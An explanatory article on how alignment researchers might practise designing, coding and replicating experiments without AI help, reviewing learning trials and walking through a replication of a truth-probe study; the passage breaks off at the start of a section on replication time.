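# Unassisted practice for alignment researchers: formats for designing and coding experiments without AI

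## What unassisted practice is and why alignment researchers consider it

Unassisted practice is work that a person does without help from AI to learn, maintain or test a skill. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as intended and how to detect when they do not. Much of their work consists of experiments on AI models, and until about 2024 they wrote nearly all the code for those experiments themselves. Coding assistants, which are AI systems that write, complete or explain code, now produce most of the code at the leading AI companies. The most capable assistants, called agents, carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing an experiment, running it and fixing whatever breaks. Some researchers therefore set aside sessions to do part of this work without AI.

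### An alignment experiment, step by step

For several years, alignment researchers have studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day have to judge the work of systems more capable than they are, and researchers can simulate that situation now by having a small model supervise a large one.

The question is too broad to test directly, so the researcher narrows it to a hypothesis that could turn out false. One such hypothesis is that a large model trained on a small model's partly wrong answers will be more accurate than the small model. The researcher then chooses a small model as the supervisor, a large model as the student, and a dataset of problems with known answers, and sets some of the problems aside for the final score. The code has the small model answer the training problems, trains the large model on those answers, and scores the large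 model on the problems set aside.

That score means little without baselines, the figures against which the researcher compares it. This experiment has two. The floor is the accuracy of the small model on its own, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it trains on correct answers. The result is the share of the distance between them that the student covers:

gap recovered = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

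If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 90%, a student that scored 67% would have recovered 7 of the 30 points, or about 23% of the gap, and one that scored 89% would have recovered about 97%.

The last step is interpreting the result, which is easy to do badly. A figure of 97% might mean that the training method works, that correct answers leaked into the training data, or that the method exploits a quirk of this one dataset and would fail on a larger model. Somebody has to think of a further check for each possibility.

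Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own research, reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The efforts were unequal, since two people work something like 80 hours in an ordinary week. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is the kind of limit that anyone interpreting the result has to catch.

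### How much of the work AI does now

AI agents are unusually well suited to problems with known lowest and highest scores and automatic scoring. For ordinary research, the best figures come from the AI companies. These figures date from May to October 2026, so the shares at the end of the year are probably somewhat higher.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's research into six phases, following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown notably since. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries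 out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents also still need steering, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

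Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. One employee quoted in Anthropic's account had written no code for about five months. On a standard exercise in speeding up a small training program, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one.

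People keep their clearest lead over AI in choosing what to do, though the lead is shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour and asked several models for the next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen poorly, and another copy of Claude judged the choices, so the figures are better evidence that models are improving than that they choose better than people.

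In an experiment like the one above, agents now do most of the coding and much of the running and debugging. They can also set up baselines and propose hypotheses when given a clear goal. People mostly choose the question, decide what counts as success and judge whether to believe the answer.

None of these figures covers alignment teams separately. There is a little evidence in Anthropic's comparison of how its own teams use Claude, where alignment and safety staff used it to visualize their data. That task is at the edge of their expertise, and how much of their core work they hand over remains unclear.

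The outside evidence is limited. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

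Agents have also taken over some of the help colleagues used to give. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Junior researchers may now watch an agent fix a bug instead of watching a senior colleague find it.

It is unclear whether people can oversee research that moves this way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics because existing benchmarks do not show whether oversight keeps pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise lists the oversight of agents among three things the public should be able to track.

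Alignment researchers consider unassisted practice because people who direct and check an AI's work may need the skills that the AI replaces. For example, someone who has never debugged a training run may accept a 97% score that came from leaked answers. Anthropic raised the same concern when it presented its trial of 52 software developers, in which those who learned a programming library with AI help did worse on a quiz than those who coded by hand.

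Unassisted practice may prove unnecessary, because the skills it maintains could stop mattering before their loss does any harm. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI-written code is as good as theirs. It also suggests that AI systems may come to acquire research judgment, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

### Learning a skill, keeping it and testing it

"Practising without AI" can refer to three different activities, and a session that is useful for one may be nearly useless for another. Suppose a bug in the script for the supervision experiment makes it load the correct answer instead of the small model's answer for one training problem in ten. The script runs without crashing, the student's score goes up, and the experiment looks like a success.

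A newcomer who has never traced such an error needs a short script, the assurance that it contains a bug, a hint when stuck, and an explanation soon afterwards, followed by another script with a related bug. Three hours alone with a thousand lines of unfamiliar code would mostly put them off debugging. An AI tutor might work well here if it explains what a data loader does without pointing to the faulty line.

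A researcher who has found dozens of such bugs gains nothing from the hints. Their concern is skill decay, the loss of performance after a period without using a skill, which regular practice at realistic difficulty may counter. They can periodically audit a script from their own current project without an agent, and they need no teacher or score to do it. This practice doesn't suit a junior researcher who started work when agents already wrote the code, because they don't yet have the skill it is meant to maintain.

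An employer who wants to know whether a candidate can find the bug needs a different exercise, with a script the candidate has not seen, the same time limit for everyone, a rule on tools that the employer can enforce, and a marking scheme fixed in advance. Hints or a script from the candidate's own project would spoil the comparison between candidates. The candidate may learn something, but only if someone explains afterwards what was wrong, and the employer has little need to do that.

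Confusing these purposes leads to wrong conclusions about ability. A learner who finds a bug after four hints has not shown that they could find it alone, and a researcher who completes a correct experiment with an agent's help has given even less evidence that they could. In Anthropic's trial of developers, one group had an AI assistant during the coding task but nobody had one during the quiz, which kept learning separate from testing.

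### Assistance rules

An assistance rule states in writing which tools a session allows and when. The common rules can be roughly ordered from strictest to loosest.

| Rule | What the person may use | What the person still does alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | An editor with completion switched off, personal notes, the help text installed with the software | Everything, including recalling how the library works |
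| Documentation and search, without AI summaries | Manuals, papers, forum answers, ordinary search results | Finding the relevant passage, judging it and adapting it |
| Autocompletion only | Suggestions for the code in progress | Planning the program and checking each suggestion |
| AI for questions but not for code | Explanations of concepts, functions and error messages | Writing every line |
| AI only after a full first attempt | No AI until the attempt is complete, then any tool | Producing a whole first version to compare with the AI's |

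The ladder is only rough, because autocompletion supplies code without explanation, while the question-only rule below it lets a model explain things but not write code. The question-only rule is better for a researcher who wants to stay fluent in writing code, even though it permits long conversations with a model. Someone practising the conceptual side might reasonably choose autocompletion.

The last rule restricts the order of work but not the choice of tools. It can be very demanding if someone has defined what counts as a full attempt. Without a definition, a busy researcher will count ten minutes of sketching. For code, a full attempt might be a program that runs to the end and prints a result. For an experiment design, it might be a page that names the hypothesis, the baselines and the finding that would count against the hypothesis.

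Formats for unassisted practice need written rules because "without AI" can now describe quite different ways of working. Search engines put AI summaries above their results. Code editors complete lines by default, and some will write a whole function from a one-line comment. A researcher who closes the chat window might still start from a template that an agent wrote last week, or ask a colleague who then asks an agent.

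Unassisted practice is harder to define in alignment research because AI is also what the researcher is studying. The supervision experiment needs two language models, and other experiments use a model to generate test prompts or grade thousands of answers. Banning all AI use would make these experiments impossible, so the rule has to allow AI as a subject or instrument but not as an assistant. The same model can be both an instrument and an assistant. It is an instrument when it grades answers, but an assistant when the researcher asks it to write its own grading instructions, because those are part of the experiment's design.

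A workable rule for one session might have the researcher work from the library's documentation and source code until one o'clock, with search summaries and editor completion off. The researcher could call the models under study and the grading model, but would have to write the grading instructions personally and could not copy from earlier code that an agent wrote. If the computing cluster failed, the researcher could use any tool to repair it and would note the time. Such a rule takes two minutes to write and lets a second person repeat the session or compare results with it.

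### The formats

The formats differ in which part of an experiment they put back into the researcher's hands, and also in how well established they are.

The best-established examples come from hiring. In interview tasks without AI, candidates solve a set problem, and in work trials without AI, they do realistic work for hours or days. The rules exclude some or all assistance. Employers of alignment researchers have used such rules in parts of their hiring to test candidates.

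Writing experiment code without an assistant means programming and debugging all or part of an experiment by hand. Among alignment researchers, this practice is documented as advice to learners. Newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, are advised to write the code in tutorials themselves and use a chatbot as a tutor. They are also advised to rewrite key experiments by hand before publishing if a model wrote most of the original code. Regular practice of this kind for experienced researchers is only a proposal.

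AI-free replication means repeating a published experiment, from method to result, without AI help. Replication has long been a standard first project in the field, but current advice usually encourages researchers to use AI for it. The AI-free version is mostly a proposal.

In hand derivation, a researcher works out a mathematical result step by step, on paper or at a board. Mathematics students have long done this, but it is also still a proposal as regular practice for alignment researchers who could ask a model for the proof.

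One proposed format is to design an experiment before consulting AI. The researcher writes down the hypothesis, the baselines and the expected result, and only then asks a model for criticism. The format is meant to exercise the part of research where people still contribute most.

A manual day is a scheduled day on which a whole team works without AI. For alignment teams this is also a proposal, and it is the most demanding one for an organization because everyone's AI agents stop at once.

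## What experiments show about learning with and without AI

Researchers usually study how AI affects learning by giving some people AI help with a task and others none, then testing everyone without AI. The trial closest to alignment researchers' own work, which Anthropic presented, involved 52 software developers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes it in full.

### Learning a new library

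Everyone in the trial had used Python for more than a year and used it at least weekly, but nobody had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to work with a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other 26 had only the instructions and web search. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One had to print each passing second while other functions ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones.

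Then everyone took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. By Anthropic's account, the AI group averaged 50% and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. A common measure for such a gap is Cohen's d, which divides it by the spread of individual scores:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

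Here d was 0.738. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average hand coder did better than about 77% of the AI group. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in a hundred trials (p = 0.01). With so few participants, the true size of the gap is uncertain, and a rough 95% interval for d runs from 0.2 to 1.3. The headline figure of 17% also looks slightly too high, because Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%.

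The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone in that group completed both programs, while four of the people coding by hand ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the hand coders had met more errors, with a median of three against one, and more of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as forgetting to wait for a background function to finish. This is plausible, but they had not planned the breakdown by question type. The quiz deliberately left out code writing, since people can fix a syntax error with a quick search. The trial is therefore better evidence of whether people can check code than of whether they can write it fluently.

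Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot study, about 35% of the group used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and watch screen recordings.

### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort most of the AI group by how they had worked.

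| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the assistant fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
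| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who coded by hand, which is encouraging for a rule that allows questions but not code. The 86% is much weaker evidence because it comes from two people. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so typing probably teaches little.

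These patterns are correlations, because participants were randomly assigned access to the assistant but chose how to use it. Those who were curious about Trio, or already understood this kind of programming, may have been more likely to ask about concepts and would have scored well anyway.

Such differences between people can be large. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people access to GPT-5 while they practised fractions, then took it away. People who had access but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, while people who never had access solved 77%. Unused access is unlikely to have taught anyone fractions, so the two groups probably differed from the start, even though they had done about equally well on an easy pretest. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill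 Development*, a 2026 study of logic puzzles in which people chose whether to ask for AI help. Those who asked later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who did not.

### Experts and agents

The developers were new to Trio but not to programming. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, yet more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience, and the developers who coded by hand scored higher on average at every level of experience. So the result may well apply to an experienced researcher who is learning something new. It provides no evidence about skill decay, and little about expertise that takes years to build, since the developers spent only an hour with an unfamiliar library.

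Some evidence suggests that experts learn from AI help where novices don't. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This may be because senior lawyers can see why a suggested clause is better, while junior lawyers just accept it.

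A chat assistant is also very different from the agents that alignment researchers now use. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because using them takes less thought. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, while the others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines.

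Participants who used the agent worked faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own programs. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, those participants did worse than the others.

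This result is worrying for anyone who has to vouch for an experiment an agent wrote. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the questions concerned one program and every participant had some AI help. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models. Newer models may not change the result much, since *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between model versions, though the versions it discusses, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are chatbots that predate today's agents.

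### Trials in which AI help did harm

In one of the largest trials, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practising mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). One group used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had used only textbooks and notes, according to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). The version with hints removed nearly all of the harm but did not leave students better off than practice without AI.

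Fifteen minutes of AI use may slightly lower people's performance when they then work without it. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it. The AI group solved 57% of the final problems, and the other group solved 74%. But the screening had removed more of the weaker people from the group without AI, which exaggerated the gap. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fairer pretest, the AI group solved 71% and the other group 77%, a smaller but more trustworthy difference. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, so part of the difference may reflect lost patience rather than lost ability.

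*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 55 students who completed three short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the search group 69%. On ten questions about the programs afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with. However, some of the questions were about details of the submitted solutions, and a student could forget those and still have become a better programmer.

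Longer trials are rarer. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui with 120 participants. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

The longest training programme in this group lasted 12 weeks. Stefanos Poulidis, who ran it with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, describes the results in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge). The participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). All of them received automatic tips at key moments in their games, and one group could also press a button for more help whenever they liked.

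The group with the button improved by 30% and the group without it by 64%. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although many knew it was bad for them. They also played 24% fewer training games. The harm came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but that the player could have solved. Help with trivial or hopeless positions made little difference.

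Strong players overused the button too, and the gap was still there weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online journal. This is good evidence for deciding on an assistance rule before a session starts, because people who decide in the moment tend to give in. The result doesn't support banning AI, since the more successful group also had AI tips.

### Trials in which AI help did good

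Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result to Shen and Tamkin. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay on it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who could use AI while learning scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference is less certain (p = 0.068). Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because the AI group broke the test's rules more often. Leaving out the students who admitted it cuts the immediate effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

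This trial's result is consistent with those of 14 other trials that compared students with and without AI on a later unaided test. Contractor and Reyes combined those trials and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They included only trials with students, so their average doesn't cover Shen and Tamkin's developers or Liu and colleagues' online volunteers.

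The programming trials among the 14 are less favourable to AI than the average, but none found a clear loss of learning. Among 275 students in Munich who did a Java exercise, those with ChatGPT learned almost exactly as much as those without AI. Children aged 10 to 17 who learned Python with a code generator did about as well as those without it on an immediate test, and perhaps somewhat better a week later. Two small trials with German university students found gains that could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin's result should therefore not be expected every time people learn to code with AI.

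The most striking example of AI help improving learning comes from a study of writing. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of clear writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, others practised alone, and a third group did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI did best, scoring 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, and their lead was just as large a day later. They had also put less effort into practising.

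In the same research, people who had practised alone wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised. In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as those who practised with the tool. They seem to have learned from a good example, which the people practising alone never saw.

The results are reasonably consistent with the idea that AI help does harm when it replaces the activity that the later test requires. Trio users who let the assistant fix their bugs got less practice at fixing bugs. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the test covered facts and concepts, and most students who used AI had it explain them. The few who had it write their essays got much better marks that day, but their advantage was gone a week later.

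Randomized trials also provide evidence for this. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners towards a particular way of using the same AI tool, for example by having it withhold answers or requiring learners to take notes. Steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four trials and made no clear difference in the other two. This is stronger evidence than the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's recordings because the learners did not choose their own group.

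Most of these trials also provide little evidence about how saving time with AI affects learning. Students in the essay trial spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, whereas people at work often use AI to finish sooner. If they spend the saved time on something else, they may learn less overall, even if they learn more per hour with AI.

### Why doing the work oneself might help

Retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again, is one of the best-established forms of effortful learning. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread did better. A week later, the rereading group remembered 42% of the material and the recall group remembered 56%. Writing a training loop from memory is retrieval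 practice, while reading one written by an agent is closer to rereading. The study also suggests that a quiz right after a session can favour a method that works less well over time.

The generation effect is the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf demonstrated it in 1978 with pairs of related words. Some people read a pair such as "rapid" and "fast", while others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and supplied the second word themselves. Those who supplied the second word remembered it better. In coding, the equivalent would be working out which function comes next instead of accepting a completion.

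Errors can help people learn when a correction follows. In a 2009 study by Nate Kornell, Matthew Hays and Robert Bjork, people guessed a word related to, say, "whale" before seeing the answer, "mammal". Those who guessed wrongly remembered the answer better than people who spent the whole time studying the pair. There is a hint of the same effect in chess, a skill that takes years to learn. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 online players and found that AI feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. However, the players chose when to ask for feedback, and they mostly asked after doing well.

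Learning word pairs is very different from debugging a broken training run, and none of the AI trials shows which of these mechanisms was at work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly argues that the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues establish neither a lasting loss of skill nor that people's engagement with the task explains the results.

### When examples teach more than struggle

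Beginners often learn more from worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out, than from trying to solve the same problems unaided, so harder practice is not always better. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes than students who had spent the time solving problems.

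The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner searching for a move that might work has little attention left for understanding why the right one works. As people learn more, the benefit of examples shrinks and can reverse, because an expert gains little from reading steps they could have worked out themselves.

AI is a cheap source of worked examples. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who saw mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those without help by 1.85%. The cover letters probably also served as worked examples.

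Beginners working without AI can also lose time to problems unrelated to what they are trying to learn. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, only 60% of the people without AI finished both Trio programs in time, and several got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, and the people without AI still learned more than the AI group. Someone new to interpretability may likewise learn more from reading a good experiment closely and then changing one part of it than from writing one from scratch.

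### What a practice session needs

If these results hold for alignment research, a session should start with a real attempt. Before asking for help with the supervision experiment whose script leaks correct answers into the training data, the researcher could write down which line is at fault, why, and how fixing it should change the score. The best support for this comes from the Turkish students, who did much better on the exam when the chatbot had withheld answers. The evidence doesn't show how long the attempt should last. In a Berlin trial that Contractor and Reyes cite, making students read for ten minutes before using an AI tutor had no clear benefit.

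The attempt also needs feedback. The people who practised cover letters alone learned little without it. For the faulty script, the feedback might be the known location of the bug, a colleague's review or an agent's diagnosis. Using an agent is fine at this stage, but the researcher still has to compare its answer with their own. A corrected script without an explanation would teach them roughly as little as the Trio users learned when they had the assistant fix their code.

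Finally, the task should be close to the skill the researcher wants. Someone who wants to catch leaked answers in experiments written by agents should practise on unfamiliar scripts with realistic faults. Writing data loaders from scratch may also help, but no trial here tested that. For practice at finding leaks, researchers can be given the library's syntax and a working computing cluster so that they spend their time looking for the leak.

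## Repeating published results without AI

Practice needs feedback, and a published experiment can provide it because its result is already known. Replicating papers without AI is mostly a proposal today, but everyone who replicated a paper before coding assistants existed worked this way, and a few recorded the time and resources it took.

People use the word "replication" for two different tasks, an inconsistency that *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes across several fields. It can mean rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether the same numbers appear, or writing new code from the paper's text. Writing new code is much better practice because the person has to make decisions that they could skip by rerunning the original code, but most of the evidence is about rerunning code.

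### The procedure

1. Choose a paper with a small model and one central figure or number.
2. Write down the expected result, and how far from it the outcome could fall before it counts as a failure.
3. Rebuild the method from the text alone, and note every choice that the text leaves open.
4. Run it, starting with a few examples that are easy to check by eye.
5. List every difference from the published result, with its cause or the best guess at one.
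6. Only then open the authors' code or ask an AI for a review.

The open choices in step 3 are often small. In social science, *LLM-Assisted Replication* attributes failed reproductions to unstated decisions about missing values, which cases to leave out and how to transform variables. People probably learn the most from step 5, because each suspected cause is a small hypothesis that they can test by changing one line and running the code again. The authors' code has to stay unread until the end, because someone who has seen it can no longer find out whether they would have noticed the missing detail.

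### An example: probes for true and false statements

Language models sometimes output falsehoods even though they appear to have the correct information, and it would be useful to detect this from their internal state. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a linear probe, a very simple classifier, can tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activations.

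A researcher could try to repeat one of their results in an afternoon. In LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. The model's 13 billion parameters take up about 26 gigabytes at the usual precision, so they fit on one large rented graphics processor.

The training data are sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", plus a matching set with "smaller". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, without the multiples of ten. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, which is the size Marks and Tegmark report for each set. The researcher can therefore check this step before loading a model.

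The second dataset has 354 sentences of the form "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", about half of them true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous words by hand. Nobody can recover those deletions from the paper's text, so anyone repeating the result has to make a new word list and record it as the first difference from the original.

The next step is to choose which layer and token to take activations from. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) as the model processes a sentence. Marks and Tegmark chose using an experiment called patching. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same statement about Toronto, and recorded which replacements pushed the model towards answering "true". The activations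 at the end of the statement had a large effect. For LLaMA-2-13B they chose layer 15, at the full stop, and the afternoon version can use the same layer and token.

The probe itself needs only two averages. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, does the same for the false ones, and subtracts:

direction = mean of true − mean of false

Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of several thousand. If the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2), the direction would be (2, −1). To classify a statement, the researcher subtracts the average of the whole dataset from its activation, multiplies the result by the direction entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the total is positive, the probe labels the statement true. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the overall average is (2, 1.5). A statement with activation (4, 2) becomes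 (2, 0.5) after the subtraction and scores 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so the probe labels it true.

The test on Spanish vocabulary uses the same direction without retraining. If the probe had only picked up something about numbers, it should score around 50%. But a correct direction can also score 50% if the researcher subtracts the wrong average. Spanish sentences differ from number sentences in many ways unrelated to truth, so if the researcher subtracts the average of the number sentences, all the Spanish ones may land on the same side of zero. Marks and Tegmark centre each dataset on its own average, but they explain this in their section on visualization and mention centring for the probes only in a footnote. The detail is therefore easy to miss, and tracking it down is good practice.

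An inflated score is more dangerous than one that is too low, because people are less likely to look for the bug behind it. Two mistakes could easily inflate the score here.

The first is to mistake likely text for true text. In the Spanish dataset, whether a statement is true correlates at 0.95 with the probability that the larger LLaMA-2-70B assigns it, so a probe that detected only likely text would do very well. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and it was accurate on the Spanish statements. The remedy is to test on negated statements too. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. For negated Spanish statements the correlation is −0.89, so a probe that tracks likelihood should do worse than chance on them.

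The second mistake is an unbalanced dataset. Marks and Tegmark also used statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". A dataset of this kind might have one true and one false statement about each of 100 cities, 30 of them Chinese. If the researcher picks the false countries evenly from a list of 50, "China" will end 30 true statements and only one or two false ones. A probe could then score well on new cities by recognizing the word "China". In an appendix that a hurried reader would skip, Marks and Tegmark explain that they avoided this by choosing each false country about as often as it appeared in the true statements. In this example, that would put "China" at the end of more than 20 false statements.

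### An afternoon, a week, or one's own experiment

| | An afternoon | A week | One's own key experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher rebuilds | One figure or number | The main experiments of one paper | The result that a forthcoming paper depends on |
| Truth-probe version | Train on numbers, test on Spanish | Add patching, other kinds of probe and interventions | A probe on a newer model, first coded by an agent |
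| What to compare it with | The published number | The published tables | The agent's version, stage by stage |
| Main purpose | Keeping or learning a skill | Learning a method in depth | Catching errors before publication |

The week-long version takes the researcher from a correlation to a causal claim. The afternoon's probe shows that information about truth is present in the model, but the model might not use it. To test that, Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and measured how the model's own answers changed. With D as the probability of answering "true" minus the probability of answering "false", the effect is:

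effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction trained on statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85. The direction found by logistic regression, the standard method, had an effect of 0.33, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. Someone who repeats only the accuracy measurements would miss this difference.

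They would also miss the puzzling result that the direction trained on merely likely text had an effect of 0.70, even though it classified statements poorly overall. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the link between likelihood and truth in the Spanish test set is the cause, but they list the question as open.

A week is not much time to repeat a published result. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests one-week research sprints for people training in AI safety. One reader argued in reply that organizers would need to set very specific projects of 20 to 30 hours, because participants would otherwise feel lost.

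In September 2025, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda advised rewriting one's own key AI-written experiments by hand to guard against bugs the AI had introduced. It is unknown how many researchers follow this advice.

The best starting point is probably the methods section of the researcher's own draft, used without looking at the agent's code. If the draft doesn't give enough detail to rebuild the experiment, readers won't be able to rebuild it either. Suppose the agent's probe scored 96% and the handwritten one scores 81%. The researcher can compare the number of sentences, then the activations for a single sentence, then the probes' directions, and look for the fault at the first stage where the two versions differ.

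Agreement between the versions rules out most coding errors but not design flaws. If the researcher planned to test only on the Spanish statements, both versions will give a high score to a probe that tracks how likely the text is.

A second agent could also write an independent version in minutes, which is probably worth doing first if the only goal is to catch bugs. However, two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and a second agent's version doesn't improve the researcher's own understanding. No study has compared this method with having the researcher write the second version without AI.

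### How long it takes

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Matthew Rahtz, 2018) is an unusually full record of a replication from before coding assistants. Rahtz reproduced an influential alignment paper in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained a program from people's choices between pairs of short video clips, instead of from a score.

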